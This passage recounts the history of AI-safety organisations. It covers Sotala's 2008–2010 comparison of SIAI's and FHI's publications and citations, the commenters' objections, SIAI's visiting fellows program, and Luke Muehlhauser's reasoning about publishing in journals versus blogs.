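Sotala compared SIAI with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* while deciding where to donate. As a former fellow he had some reason to favor SIAI, but he found FHI's record "a lot more impressive".

SIAI had 15 papers on its website from those three years. One had a single citation and the others had none. FHI highlighted 22 journal articles with 59 citations between them, and had also produced 34 book chapters and given 95 invited talks. One article, online in draft since 2006, accounted for 39 of the citations. Leaving out that article and adding FHI's report on whole brain emulation gives a total of 35. Money explains little of the difference, since FHI's budget for the year from October 2008 was only 13% more than SIAI's revenue in 2009, and both had few salaried researchers.

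The people who replied had better explanations. FHI studied many subjects, and its most cited article was about improving human mental abilities, not AI. Some of its associates drew their salaries elsewhere, so FHI was getting credit for work it hadn't paid for and they might have done anyway. Sotala himself doubted that citations meant much so soon after publication. He also thought Yudkowsky's blog essays might turn out to matter more than all the papers from both institutes, and noted that LessWrong had received over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. Another commenter pointed out that academics can cite a paper, but not a blog, and be taken seriously.

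Sotala also counted SIAI's 27 visiting fellows, who had attended universities including Harvard, Cambridge and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. A commenter objected that this was an input rather than a result, since the list would look just as good if the fellows had "twiddled their thumbs all day". That's fair, but the program was partly meant to find people for the institute, and it found at least one, Luke Muehlhauser. He had thought he wasn't special enough even for an unpaid place, but a volunteer talked him into applying. He became SIAI's executive director in November 2011, nine months after first making contact. By then Vassar had given up his salary to start a medical company, though he kept the title of president until he left in 2012.

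Muehlhauser had argued in March 2011 that SIAI should publish in mainstream journals, partly because doing so would make it look more credible and reduce the time it spent answering the same questions. He changed his mind within weeks of moving to the Bay Area. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he explained that more people read blog posts than journals, that most of the work on a journal article comes after the main ideas are on paper, and that publication takes four months to two years. He said researchers who need tenure have to put up with this, but SIAI's researchers did not have to.

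These are good reasons to avoid journals but not to avoid writing, and Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should publish more. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the thinking already done. Vassar had made publication a priority almost three years earlier, and the institute had since housed more than two dozen fellows. If Muehlhauser's estimate was right, SIAI still lacked people to write up its ideas, and outsiders couldn't check them until someone did.
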